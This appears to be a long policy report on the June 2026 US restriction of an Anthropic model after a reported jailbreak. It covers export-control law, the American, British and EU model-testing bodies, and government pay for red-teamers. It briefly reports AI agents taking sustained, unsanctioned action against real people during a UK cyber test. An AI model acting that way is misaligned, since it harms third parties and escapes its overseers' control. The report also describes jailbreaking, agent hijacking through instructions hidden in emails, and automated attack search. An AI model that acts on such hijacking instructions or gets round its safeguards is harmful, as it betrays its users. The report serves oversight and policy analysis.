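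Kessler's answer fits "is informed" letters in general, but one of the grounds Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1), concerns technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on such technology, including by informing a person that they need a licence. According to GAO's summary, subsection (a) requires a regular process with Defense, Energy and State to identify the technology, and a period for public comment. That process must also consider how the technology is developing abroad and whether controls would limit its spread, which is close to asking what an adversary would gain.

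If officials had never identified Mythos-class models through this process, Lutnick arguably could not use the interim power and had to rely on the military-intelligence rule. The government could reply that it had already considered AI as a field, because BIS told GAO that it uses the process to evaluate fields such as AI and quantum computing. That seems to me a weak reading of the statute, since evaluating a field is different from identifying which technology within it needs control.

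The administration was also still developing its test for dangerous models. The president's order of June 2 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and to decide which models it should cover. Lutnick sent his letter ten days after the order, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* concludes that the process was almost certainly unfinished by then. BIS therefore had no agreed threshold for models comparable to the performance figures it uses for chips.

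### Earlier controls on hacking tools and encryption

The closest precedent began in December 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They were trying to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Their definition covered software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections in order to extract or alter data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to products for creating, delivering or operating such software, and to technology for developing it.

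The trouble was that security researchers do much of the same work as spyware makers. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes code that exploits it. A detailed explanation of that code could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so sending it to a software company abroad might need an export licence. Showing it to a foreign colleague at the next desk might also need one under the deemed-export rule.

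BIS proposed a rule to carry out the agreement in May 2015. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that supported exploits for previously unknown flaws. Many security researchers and companies objected during the comment period. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, and that users would be left exposed while engineers waited for permission to discuss a flaw. BIS withdrew the proposal that summer and promised a new one.

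A better American rule could not fix the international text, so in 2016 the US government reopened negotiations with the other members. Technical experts, including Moussouris, joined the effort. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt the technology people exchange when they report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS published its revised rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

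The dispute over the test scripts in Amazon's experiment centered on the same difficulty. Practitioners could point this out in 2015 before the rule took effect, but the June 2026 order took effect on the evening Anthropic received it, and the practitioners' letter came afterwards. The 2015 precedent shows that competent officials can misread security work when they rely on a definition that sounds precise, and that specialists can correct the mistake if officials ask them early enough. It does not show that export officials should always wait for public comment, since a dangerous jailbreak could do its damage in days.

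Encryption controls in the 1990s had a clearer division of labour. The government treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, when President Clinton moved most commercial products to the Commerce Department. The NSA had the expertise to judge how strong an exported product could be before it hampered American intelligence, though it also had a stake in the answer because it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Export officials applied limits on the length of the key that unlocks a message. The government relaxed most of these limits in 2000 after years of complaints that they helped foreign competitors. Each additional bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so searching all 56-bit keys takes 65,536 times as much work as searching all 40-bit keys. A licensing officer could read the key length in a product's specification without knowing how to break the cipher. An assessor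 can't read a jailbreak's success rate or capability gain from a model's specification in the same way.

### Whether export officials need the skill themselves

No agency employs experts in everything it controls. A licensing officer can restrict a missile component without being able to design a missile, because the Defense Department can explain what the component does. Critics of the June order could argue that an agency without red-teamers should not decide whether a jailbreak is dangerous, but the missile example weakens that argument. Kessler's testimony does support the premise that BIS lacks red-teamers. When Rep. Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had made its own analysis, he answered that assessing models was the work of CAISI, elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

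I think it is reasonable to let BIS administer a restriction on an AI model, provided that it must consult people who can test the model and that its own staff can understand their answer. Both conditions matter, because consultation can fail even in the ordinary licensing system. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them, which the officials discovered while looking up earlier cases. BIS replied that the conditions it removed in five of the cases were redundant or irrelevant, and that it eventually imposed conditions on the other two licences. Reviewers also told GAO that they sometimes recommended denying an application to start a dispute, because that was how they could get all the relevant information. These problems arose even though the reviewing departments have a formal right to take part,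 which CAISI lacks when the Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter.

The public record shows the following about who took part in June.

| Possible adviser | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State, Defense and Energy | Kessler said there was no interagency review | Whether anyone gave informal advice |
| NSA | Bessent and Cairncross reportedly told Amodei that it had verified the jailbreak | How it tested the technique, and whether it tried other models |
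| CAISI | Kessler cited it as the body that assesses models | Whether it tested Amazon's technique or advised a restriction |
| Technical advisory committees | No reported role | Whether officials contacted individual members |

Politico's report about the NSA, as relayed by Forecast International, suggests that officials did seek a technical check. But they appear to have taken confirmation that the bypass worked as "proof" that Anthropic should withdraw the model. An engineer at BIS with some experience of AI testing could have asked which tasks the NSA had tried, how often the technique succeeded and whether GPT-5.5 could do the same. Asking those questions takes much less skill than jailbreaking a frontier model, and BIS could probably meet the need with a few hires.

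Kessler's explanation leaves the role of the jailbreak unclear. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Government testers had worked with Fable 5 before its release on June 9, but the government did not stop the launch. Lutnick could have sent the letter before the release if their earlier evaluation justified the restriction. If Amazon's finding changed the evaluation, the government needed to know what the technique could make Fable 5 do, and Kessler did not say whether anyone had measured that.

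## Government testing bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Kessler told Congress that assessing AI models was CAISI's work. The centre had about $15 million for the year and no power over any developer. The United Kingdom's testing body has several times as much money but also has no legal power over developers. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, though it uses contractors and outside experts for part of the technical work.

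### What CAISI tests and how it gets access

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, but its main role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order in late September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the new term for the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

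NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's duties, which include leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models and helps companies write voluntary standards. Its staff can therefore test whether a jailbreak works and what it makes possible beyond existing tools. But an unclassified evaluation can't include the intelligence needed to find out which foreign service wants the capability.

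CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. According to slides for an advisory committee (NIST, 2026), the agreements provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that staff may jailbreak the models. The waiver matters because developers close the accounts of people who keep attacking their safeguards, and a tester who needs 300 trials can't finish if the account is closed after 20.

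CAISI can also get access that ordinary customers never have. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. An assessor of Amazon's finding would have wanted this access to identify the harder tasks on which to try the technique.

In spring 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Commerce Department took the announcement off its website in May, which shows that CAISI did not control what it could tell the public about its own partnerships. The removal does not show that anyone cancelled the agreements, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI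 evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST.

The president's June 2 order added another voluntary route to government testing by asking companies to submit advanced models before release. The White House reportedly finished the framework for this testing by its deadline, around the start of August, but did not publish its contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

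### Skills inside the centre and skills it borrows

Transformer says CAISI's staff includes some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The best-known member is Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has also praised the centre's ability to run sophisticated tests. His opinion is informed, but his company has an interest in the matter because it would rather deal with a civilian tester it knows than with security agencies that might delay its products.

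The centre's published work is better evidence. Its staff built an automated red-teaming system that uses evolutionary search, which tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, alters them and tries again. They can then measure a model's resistance by the effort needed to break it. CAISI designed the system for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. In a jailbreak the user types the attack directly, but the same kind of search can look for effective wording. CAISI (2026) measured resistance to both hijacking and jailbreaking when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, so its staff have practised the skill needed in the June case.

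The centre draws on partners for knowledge of particular fields. One partner, Scale AI, builds tests for AI models. Together they produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and contributed its understanding of the risks, while Scale had the capacity to build the test. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Scale's policy chief said that analysing the results and making policy from them had to remain the government's job.

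CAISI also chairs a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, whose other members in March 2026 were the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War. Judging by its membership, the taskforce had most of the expertise needed to assess Amazon's finding. It could have brought model testers and intelligence analysts together on June 11 without any new law. The main press accounts of the decision don't mention the taskforce.

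An agency can belong to such a group and still lack access to the models in question. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which belongs to the taskforce through Homeland Security, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its first release, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Without access, an agency could advise on which water companies were vulnerable but could not try the model on a copy of their software.

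### Ten million dollars a year

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. It spread the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026, bringing its total for 2026 to about $15 million.

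IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, in a request prepared before Mythos appeared. IFP advocates a larger centre, but its estimate is detailed enough to check. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 42 people and $10 million for at most 28, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

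With so few people, the centre has to choose what to test. Someone who spends a month on a Chinese model can't spend that month searching for variants of a jailbreak in Fable 5. Each departure also significantly reduces how much the centre can test. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had lost staff, but didn't say how many.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says some officials attribute the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Officials knew where Burns had worked before they appointed him. A government might reasonably worry about a chief tester who had just left one of the companies he would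 test, but it would normally respond by keeping him out of decisions about that company.

His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

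Fall had been director for two months when the Fable 5 dispute began. His staff could supply the technical answers, but a director also has to get those answers to people who are about to make a decision. As a newcomer whose predecessor had lasted four days, he was poorly placed to tell two cabinet secretaries that they were concluding too much from a demonstration.

### Which reports stopped

Around the time of Fable 5's release, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the June 2 order. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Cairncross and Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security. Some other officials resented this and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The instruction probably predates the dispute over Amazon's finding, so the disagreement over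 who tests models explains it better than a wish to hide a particular result about Fable 5.

Members of Congress from both parties quickly objected. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the research helps the people who build models and the tests for them. On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to complain that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

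Later press accounts often state that the centre no longer publishes research. That is too broad, as its output after June shows.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| July 23 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | A Chinese model, compared with American ones |
| October 16 | Guidance on incidents, with the NSA and CISA | AI agents that act without instruction |
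| October 28 | DualChem, published by Scale AI | Chemistry questions for about 30 models |

No government assessment of an American frontier model and its safeguards has been published. The Kimi K3 report comes nearest, but it includes American models only for comparison and with their safeguards off, so it does not measure how hard those safeguards are to break. This gap matters in a jailbreak dispute because the only public account of CAISI's verdict is then the developer's, as Anthropic's was in June.

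There are good reasons to keep some of these results secret. A detailed account of how testers broke a safeguard can help attackers, and a developer may refuse access if it expects the government to publish its trade secrets. But testers can usually leave out the prompts and still report the success rate, the time spent and the models they compared. UK AISI publishes results of this kind, which suggests that some results can be published safely.

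### Reports to the White House

On November 8, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that officials at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials who declined to be named, and it does not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

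An informal arrangement could help. The centre's analysis seems to have had little influence in June, and a direct line to the White House might get its next warning or reassurance to the right people within hours. Some of those the AP describes also hope for more money. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An administration that dislikes a particular developer could also press for findings that make a jailbreak look worse than it is.

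Testers can protect against both dangers by writing down their conclusion before they talk to political staff and keeping the original, so that anyone who later reviews the decision can see whether the conclusion changed. Informal reporting makes such a record less likely. The danger is greater because no statute sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can change its reporting lines, and even its purpose, without asking Congress.

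According to Transformer, CAISI has exceptional talent, but neither developers nor the rest of the government have to follow its advice. The events of June suggest that this lack of authority largely cancelled the benefit of the talent. Ten more red-teamers would have improved CAISI's evidence about Fable 5, but the officials who restricted the model show little sign of having used the evidence CAISI already had.

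### What is public about the NSA

The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, at first mainly to protect the AI systems used by the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. The agency now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which is apparently the same body renamed to use the terms required by the September order. The NSA has not published the centre's budget, staff size or any results from attacking a frontier model's safeguards.

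CAISSI's most recent public work on the subject is the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government of incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance draws on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards.

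A company could follow the three agencies' guidance exactly without reporting a jailbreak. The document covers "uninstructed" actions by an agent, which it defines as actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. It therefore applies when a model escapes control by itself, but not to the kind of event that caused the June dispute, because in a jailbreak an adversary directs the model.

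The agency is clearly competent in hacking and foreign intelligence. Outsiders can't assess how well it tests AI safeguards, a narrower skill, because the only public evidence is one second-hand report that it confirmed Amazon's bypass within about a day. Its methods may be far better than that report suggests.

### UK AISI's size and money

Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put CAISI's at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The ratios differ because CAISI's funding is $15 million with the loan but $10 million from the appropriation alone. UK AISI has given its annual budget as £66 million, or roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is almost six times the larger American figure and closer to nine times the smaller one than eight.

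The later ratio also better reflects the present. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so by November the centre could no longer count on that money unless it had some left over.

A third comparison looks wrong. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of total government spending. US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion and British government spending about £1.3 trillion, or $1.7 trillion, so the American budget is about four times as large. Four times $88 million, the institute budget implied by the other two ratios, is only about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending or a larger figure for the institute.

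Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. UK AISI has advertised a technical staff of over 100, so if the ratio refers to technical staff, CAISI would have about 30, which its budget could support. UK AISI has nearly six times CAISI's budget, so it spends almost twice as much per employee. Part of the difference pays for computing power and grants to outside researchers. The budget ratio therefore exaggerates the gap in the number of people who can attack a model, though computing power also improves the testing.

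### How British findings reach developers and ministers

UK AISI is part of the government's science and technology department. It can't demand access to a model, order a repair or delay a release. Like CAISI, it gets access through agreements. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and AISI has announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications.

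Developers have practical reasons to act on the institute's findings. The institute can test a model before release, when flaws are easiest to fix, and gives the developer the working attack. The developer then changes its safeguards and may ask for another test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Results often appear in the system card, where customers and journalists read them. A company that ignored a serious finding would have to omit it from the card or publish it unfixed. This puts pressure on companies that care about their reputation for safety, but it doesn't affect a developer that never agreed to testing.

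Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that the British testers are better at finding weaknesses. It is weak evidence about how much CAISI found, because CAISI's agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, and weaknesses reported that way might never appear in a system card.

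The institute's findings reach ministers through personal ties. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. An adviser who understands the experiments can explain to the prime minister in one conversation why a bypass is or isn't alarming. In Washington in June, the treasury secretary got that explanation from Amazon's chief executive.

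Such influence depends on who holds the posts. If Leung left and her successor had no role in Downing Street, the UK AI Security Institute's tests would be as good as before, but ministers might hear of them much later. Government advisers can also come under pressure to give convenient answers. Regular publication gives some protection, and the institute has been publishing results from tests its staff began in November 2023.

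The institute has also disclosed its own failures. In 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. Testing hacking ability can itself do harm, so a government tester needs staff who can contain a model as well as staff who can break one.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its more than 125 staff include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers, so considerably fewer could test a jailbreak themselves. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it assess risks including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts also advises the office.

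The EU body's legal position is much stronger than that of its American and British counterparts. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them against attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking.

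If a jailbreak of such a model alarmed the office, it could proceed as follows.

1. Receive a formal alert from the scientific panel, or start from its own information.
2. Require the developer to hand over documents and test results.
3. Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
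4. Require the developer to reduce the risk, if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern.
5. Where necessary, require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

A developer that refuses access, gives false information or disobeys a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the decision in court. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody had described to it in writing.

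A case like Amazon's would expose gaps in the procedure. The Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Researchers who demonstrate a bypass in their own laboratory have harmed nobody, so a developer could conclude that it had nothing to report, and the office might learn of the jailbreak from the press. The procedure is also poorly suited to an emergency, because information requests and evaluations are likely to take weeks, while a technique posted online spreads in hours.

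The office also assesses "systemic risk", which is a different question from the one officials faced in Washington. Systemic risk includes threats to public health, safety and security across the EU, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU's treaties. The office could find that a jailbreak makes large cyberattacks easier, but French intelligence would judge whether a particular foreign service is likely to use it against France. French intelligence has no duty to share its evidence with the office.

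These powers are only months old, so there is little evidence of how well the office can use them. Its right to inspect source code will be most useful if its own staff know what to look for. Otherwise the office will again be relying on the company, whose engineers will have to explain the code.

### Competence, access and authority

A testing body's competence, access and authority need to be assessed separately, though discussions of who should judge a jailbreak often rank these bodies on a single scale. Competence is the ability to reproduce a technique and measure how much it helps an attacker. Access is the ability to run the right model under the right conditions. Authority is the power to make a developer act.

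| Body | Competence | Access | Authority over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Strong but few people, with partners for specialist fields | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | None |
| NSA | Strong in hacking and intelligence, little public evidence on AI safeguards | Terms not public | None over public releases, though officials act on its findings |
| UK AISI | Strong, with the longest public record of breaking frontier safeguards | By agreement | None |
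| EU AI Office | Mixed staff, contractors and an expert panel | A legal right since August 2026 | Can require repairs or withdrawal in the EU, and impose fines |
| BIS | No known model testers | None of its own | Can require a licence, which in June stopped a model worldwide |

Funding, legal authority and technical expertise cannot substitute for one another. If CAISI received $84 million, it could run many more trials, but a developer could still end its agreement the next day. If a law required developers to admit BIS officials, those officials would still need to learn how to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5.

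Voluntary access has one advantage over a legal right to access, because a willing developer also helps with the testing. Its engineers can switch off a classifier, check which model answered or explain a strange result, whereas a company under investigation will probably do only the minimum that its lawyers advise. The disadvantage is that the company can withhold its next model from a tester whose findings it dislikes.

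Officials who use their authority without consulting testers can also cut off the testers' access. The June 12 order did this to UK AISI, which probably knew more about Fable 5's weaknesses than any other outside body.

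## Pay, hiring rules and the competition for staff

On July 22, 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that recruiting anyone into government is difficult, and that people who can test frontier models are especially hard to get because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people "for tours of duty", and said this would take money, FedScoop reported.

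Kratsios was answering a question about CAISI's budget. In his written statement for the hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), he cited more than $5 billion in commitments to a programme for using AI in scientific research, but did not mention CAISI or the hiring of testers.

The pay gap he described is large. But it can't fully explain why CAISI is so small, because UK AISI offers similar salaries and has more than three times as many staff.

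### Salaries for comparable work

In February 2026 NIST advertised a post at CAISI (*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). The person hired would design and run tests of American and foreign models and help assess cyber, biological and chemical risks, which is close to the work that Amazon's finding called for. The lower of two pay bands requires a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software, and the upper band also requires experience leading technical teams. For a similar post in biology, NIST wanted upper-band candidates with achievements such as highly cited publications or influential benchmarks.

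NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), the agency's pay chart for Washington, caps salaries at $197,200, even for the heads of its divisions. Federal staff receive a supplement for the area they work in, which is 33.94% of basic pay in Washington and 46.34% around San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. But the NIST chart for San Francisco has the same cap, so the larger supplement doesn't raise the maximum salary the agency can offer a recruit.

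Removing the pay ceiling alone would change little. The top step of a federal grade normally pays 30% more than the bottom step. The highest ordinary grade starts at $169,279 in Washington, so without the ceiling its top salary would be about $220,000.

Engineers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are paid on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, which has the same ceiling. Some of them also decide licence applications. A BIS chemical engineering vacancy, reposted by the Pharma Diversity Job Board, includes "Senior Licensing Officer functions". In spring 2026 the bureau advertised for senior engineers (*General Engineer*, 2026; *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC*, 2026). It also sought two cybersecurity engineers (*Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC*, 2026), and it has advertised a more junior post licensing exports of sensors and lasers.

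The British vacancy closest to the jailbreak work described so far is in the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team, which Xander Davies leads with Eric Winsor. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to the civil service base salary. For the most senior red-teamers, the allowance is £70,395 of the £145,000 total, or nearly half. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

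The EU AI Office has less of this freedom because the European Commission pays its staff by grade, under rules that cover EU employees in general.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish salary ranges for people who test or build safeguards. The highest range is for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, which involves measuring models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is closer to jailbreak testing. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* involves building and attacking safeguards, and OpenAI also employs cybersecurity red-team specialists at a lower salary.

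| Post | Annual salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, electronics engineer | $85,447–133,142 | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, cybersecurity engineer | $102,415–158,322 | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, senior engineer (GS-14) | $143,913–187,093 | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, senior engineer (GS-15) | $169,279–197,200 | None |
| NIST, CAISI member of technical staff | $121,785–197,200 | None |
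| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | £65,000–145,000 (about $86,000–193,000) | None |
| OpenAI, cyber red-team specialist | $198,000–320,000 | Yes, amount unstated |
| Anthropic, safeguards red-team engineer | $320,000 | Amount unstated |
| OpenAI, cyber risk researcher | $380,000–500,000 | Yes, amount unstated |
| Anthropic, frontier red team (cyber) | $320,000–850,000 | Amount unstated |

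OpenAI's lowest salary for a cyber red-team specialist is $800 more than CAISI can pay anyone. OpenAI's salary range for cyber risk researchers has a midpoint of $440,000, about 2.8 times the midpoint for CAISI's technical staff. These figures understate the difference in total pay because they leave out equity, which may be worth a great deal or very little depending on the company's later share price. But a published range doesn't show where most offers fall, and Anthropic may pay $850,000 to very few people.

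The pay gap may also be growing. In February 2026, the range in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) was $295,000 to $445,000. An undated but probably more recent listing for the same post on OpenAI's careers page is 29% higher at the bottom of the range and 12% higher at the top. UK AISI's total pay for its two highest levels was the same in September 2026 as in an October 2025 advertisement copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, although it had moved part of the allowance into base salary, which slightly increases the pension.

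The pay gap is even wider for managers. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* reports that OpenAI is offering a $555,000 salary, plus equity, for a head of preparedness, who oversees tests for dangerous capabilities. The head of a NIST division could earn little more than a third of that salary.

### What $10 million buys

CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $10 million. The number of specialists this could support depends on the full cost of each, including overheads and computing. The administration's request for 2027 gives a rough figure. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the July hearing, the request would add $16.053 million to CAISI's budget and support 34 new posts, or about $472,000 per post. IFP's earlier estimate of $350,000 covers an employee's salary and overheads, so the other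 $122,000 presumably pays for computing, contractors and similar costs.

Suppose the $472,000 includes a salary of $159,500, the midpoint of CAISI's range. If the centre paid developer salaries and its other costs stayed the same, the number of specialists would be

budget ÷ ($472,000 − $159,500 + new salary).

The table applies this to CAISI's appropriation and to three larger budgets. The $20 million comes from Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, and the $27 million is the administration's request. FedScoop reported that Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year. He had proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

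| Annual budget | At CAISI's midpoint, $159,500 | At Anthropic's $320,000 | At OpenAI's midpoint, $440,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21 people | 15 | 13 |
| $20 million | 42 | 31 | 26 |
| $27 million | 57 | 42 | 35 |
| $100 million | 211 | 158 | 132 |

With $10 million, the centre could employ 21 specialists at federal pay or 13 at OpenAI salaries. With the requested $27 million, it could employ 35 at OpenAI salaries. The budget therefore affects the number of testers more than the salary does, partly because salaries are only about a third of the cost of a federal post.

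Matching OpenAI's midpoint salary for all 21 specialists would cost about $5.9 million a year, a little over a third of the increase the administration has requested. That is very little money for the federal government, so the main obstacle to paying them well is the legal limit on their salaries.

The calculation slightly understates the cost of developer pay because it leaves out equity and the higher employer contributions that come with higher salaries. It also assumes that all 34 new posts are at CAISI, but the committee's paper describes them as posts for AI work within a wider NIST programme, so the cost per CAISI post could be higher.

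The table shows the number of people but not their skill. Thirteen experienced red-teamers might find a universal jailbreak that 21 less experienced people would miss. But the larger team could well be more useful for repeating a known technique hundreds of times or running it on rival models. A centre that could pay a few people far more than the rest might do better than one that had to pay everyone the same.

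### Rules that keep people out

A recruit who accepts the salary still has to get through the hiring process. BIS accepted applications for its April engineering post and its cybersecurity posts for one week each, while NIST allowed about three weeks at CAISI. Someone working at an AI developer could easily miss a one-week window unless they were already watching the federal jobs site. Interviews, tests and a background investigation follow, and a high-level security clearance can take months. UK AISI's process can also be long, with up to six stages.

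Governments therefore need to recruit before an emergency. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June, and an agency that had started looking for a red-teamer when they went offline would probably still have been reading applications when they came back.

BIS requires its engineers to be US citizens and to qualify for a Top Secret/SCI clearance, which gives access to some of the most closely guarded intelligence. These requirements make sense for staff who need to know what foreign weapons programmes are buying, but they exclude many researchers at American AI companies. Anthropic sponsors visas for its red team, though not for every candidate.

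UK AISI may appoint people of any nationality, but it says its middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A foreign red-teamer could join the institute on arrival in London but might have to wait years to see the intelligence needed to judge who would use a jailbreak.

BIS accepted applications for the cybersecurity posts only from current federal employees and certain people who had lost federal jobs, so a private-sector tester could not apply, whatever the salary.

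Degree requirements differ too. BIS normally requires its engineers to have an engineering degree or a combination of college-level education and experience it accepts as equivalent. For CAISI's technical post, NIST counts experience but not education. A self-taught jailbreaker with a good record could therefore qualify at CAISI but would have a much harder time at BIS.

Owning equity in an AI company can also keep staff out of decisions. New CAISI staff must disclose their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, and BIS engineers must also file disclosures. Federal criminal law bars employees from taking part in official matters that would affect their finances. Someone with a large holding in Anthropic would generally have to sell it, obtain a waiver or stay out of decisions about Anthropic. They might also have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI, since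 restricting one company can help its competitor.

Shares in a private company can be hard to sell because they have no open market. Federal tax law can let an employee postpone the tax on a sale that ethics officials require, but the employee still gives up any later rise in the shares' value. For a researcher who expects the company to grow, that loss could be much larger than the difference in salary. These rules are hardest on people who have just left a frontier developer, who are also the most likely to know how its safeguards work.

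### Job security and political removal

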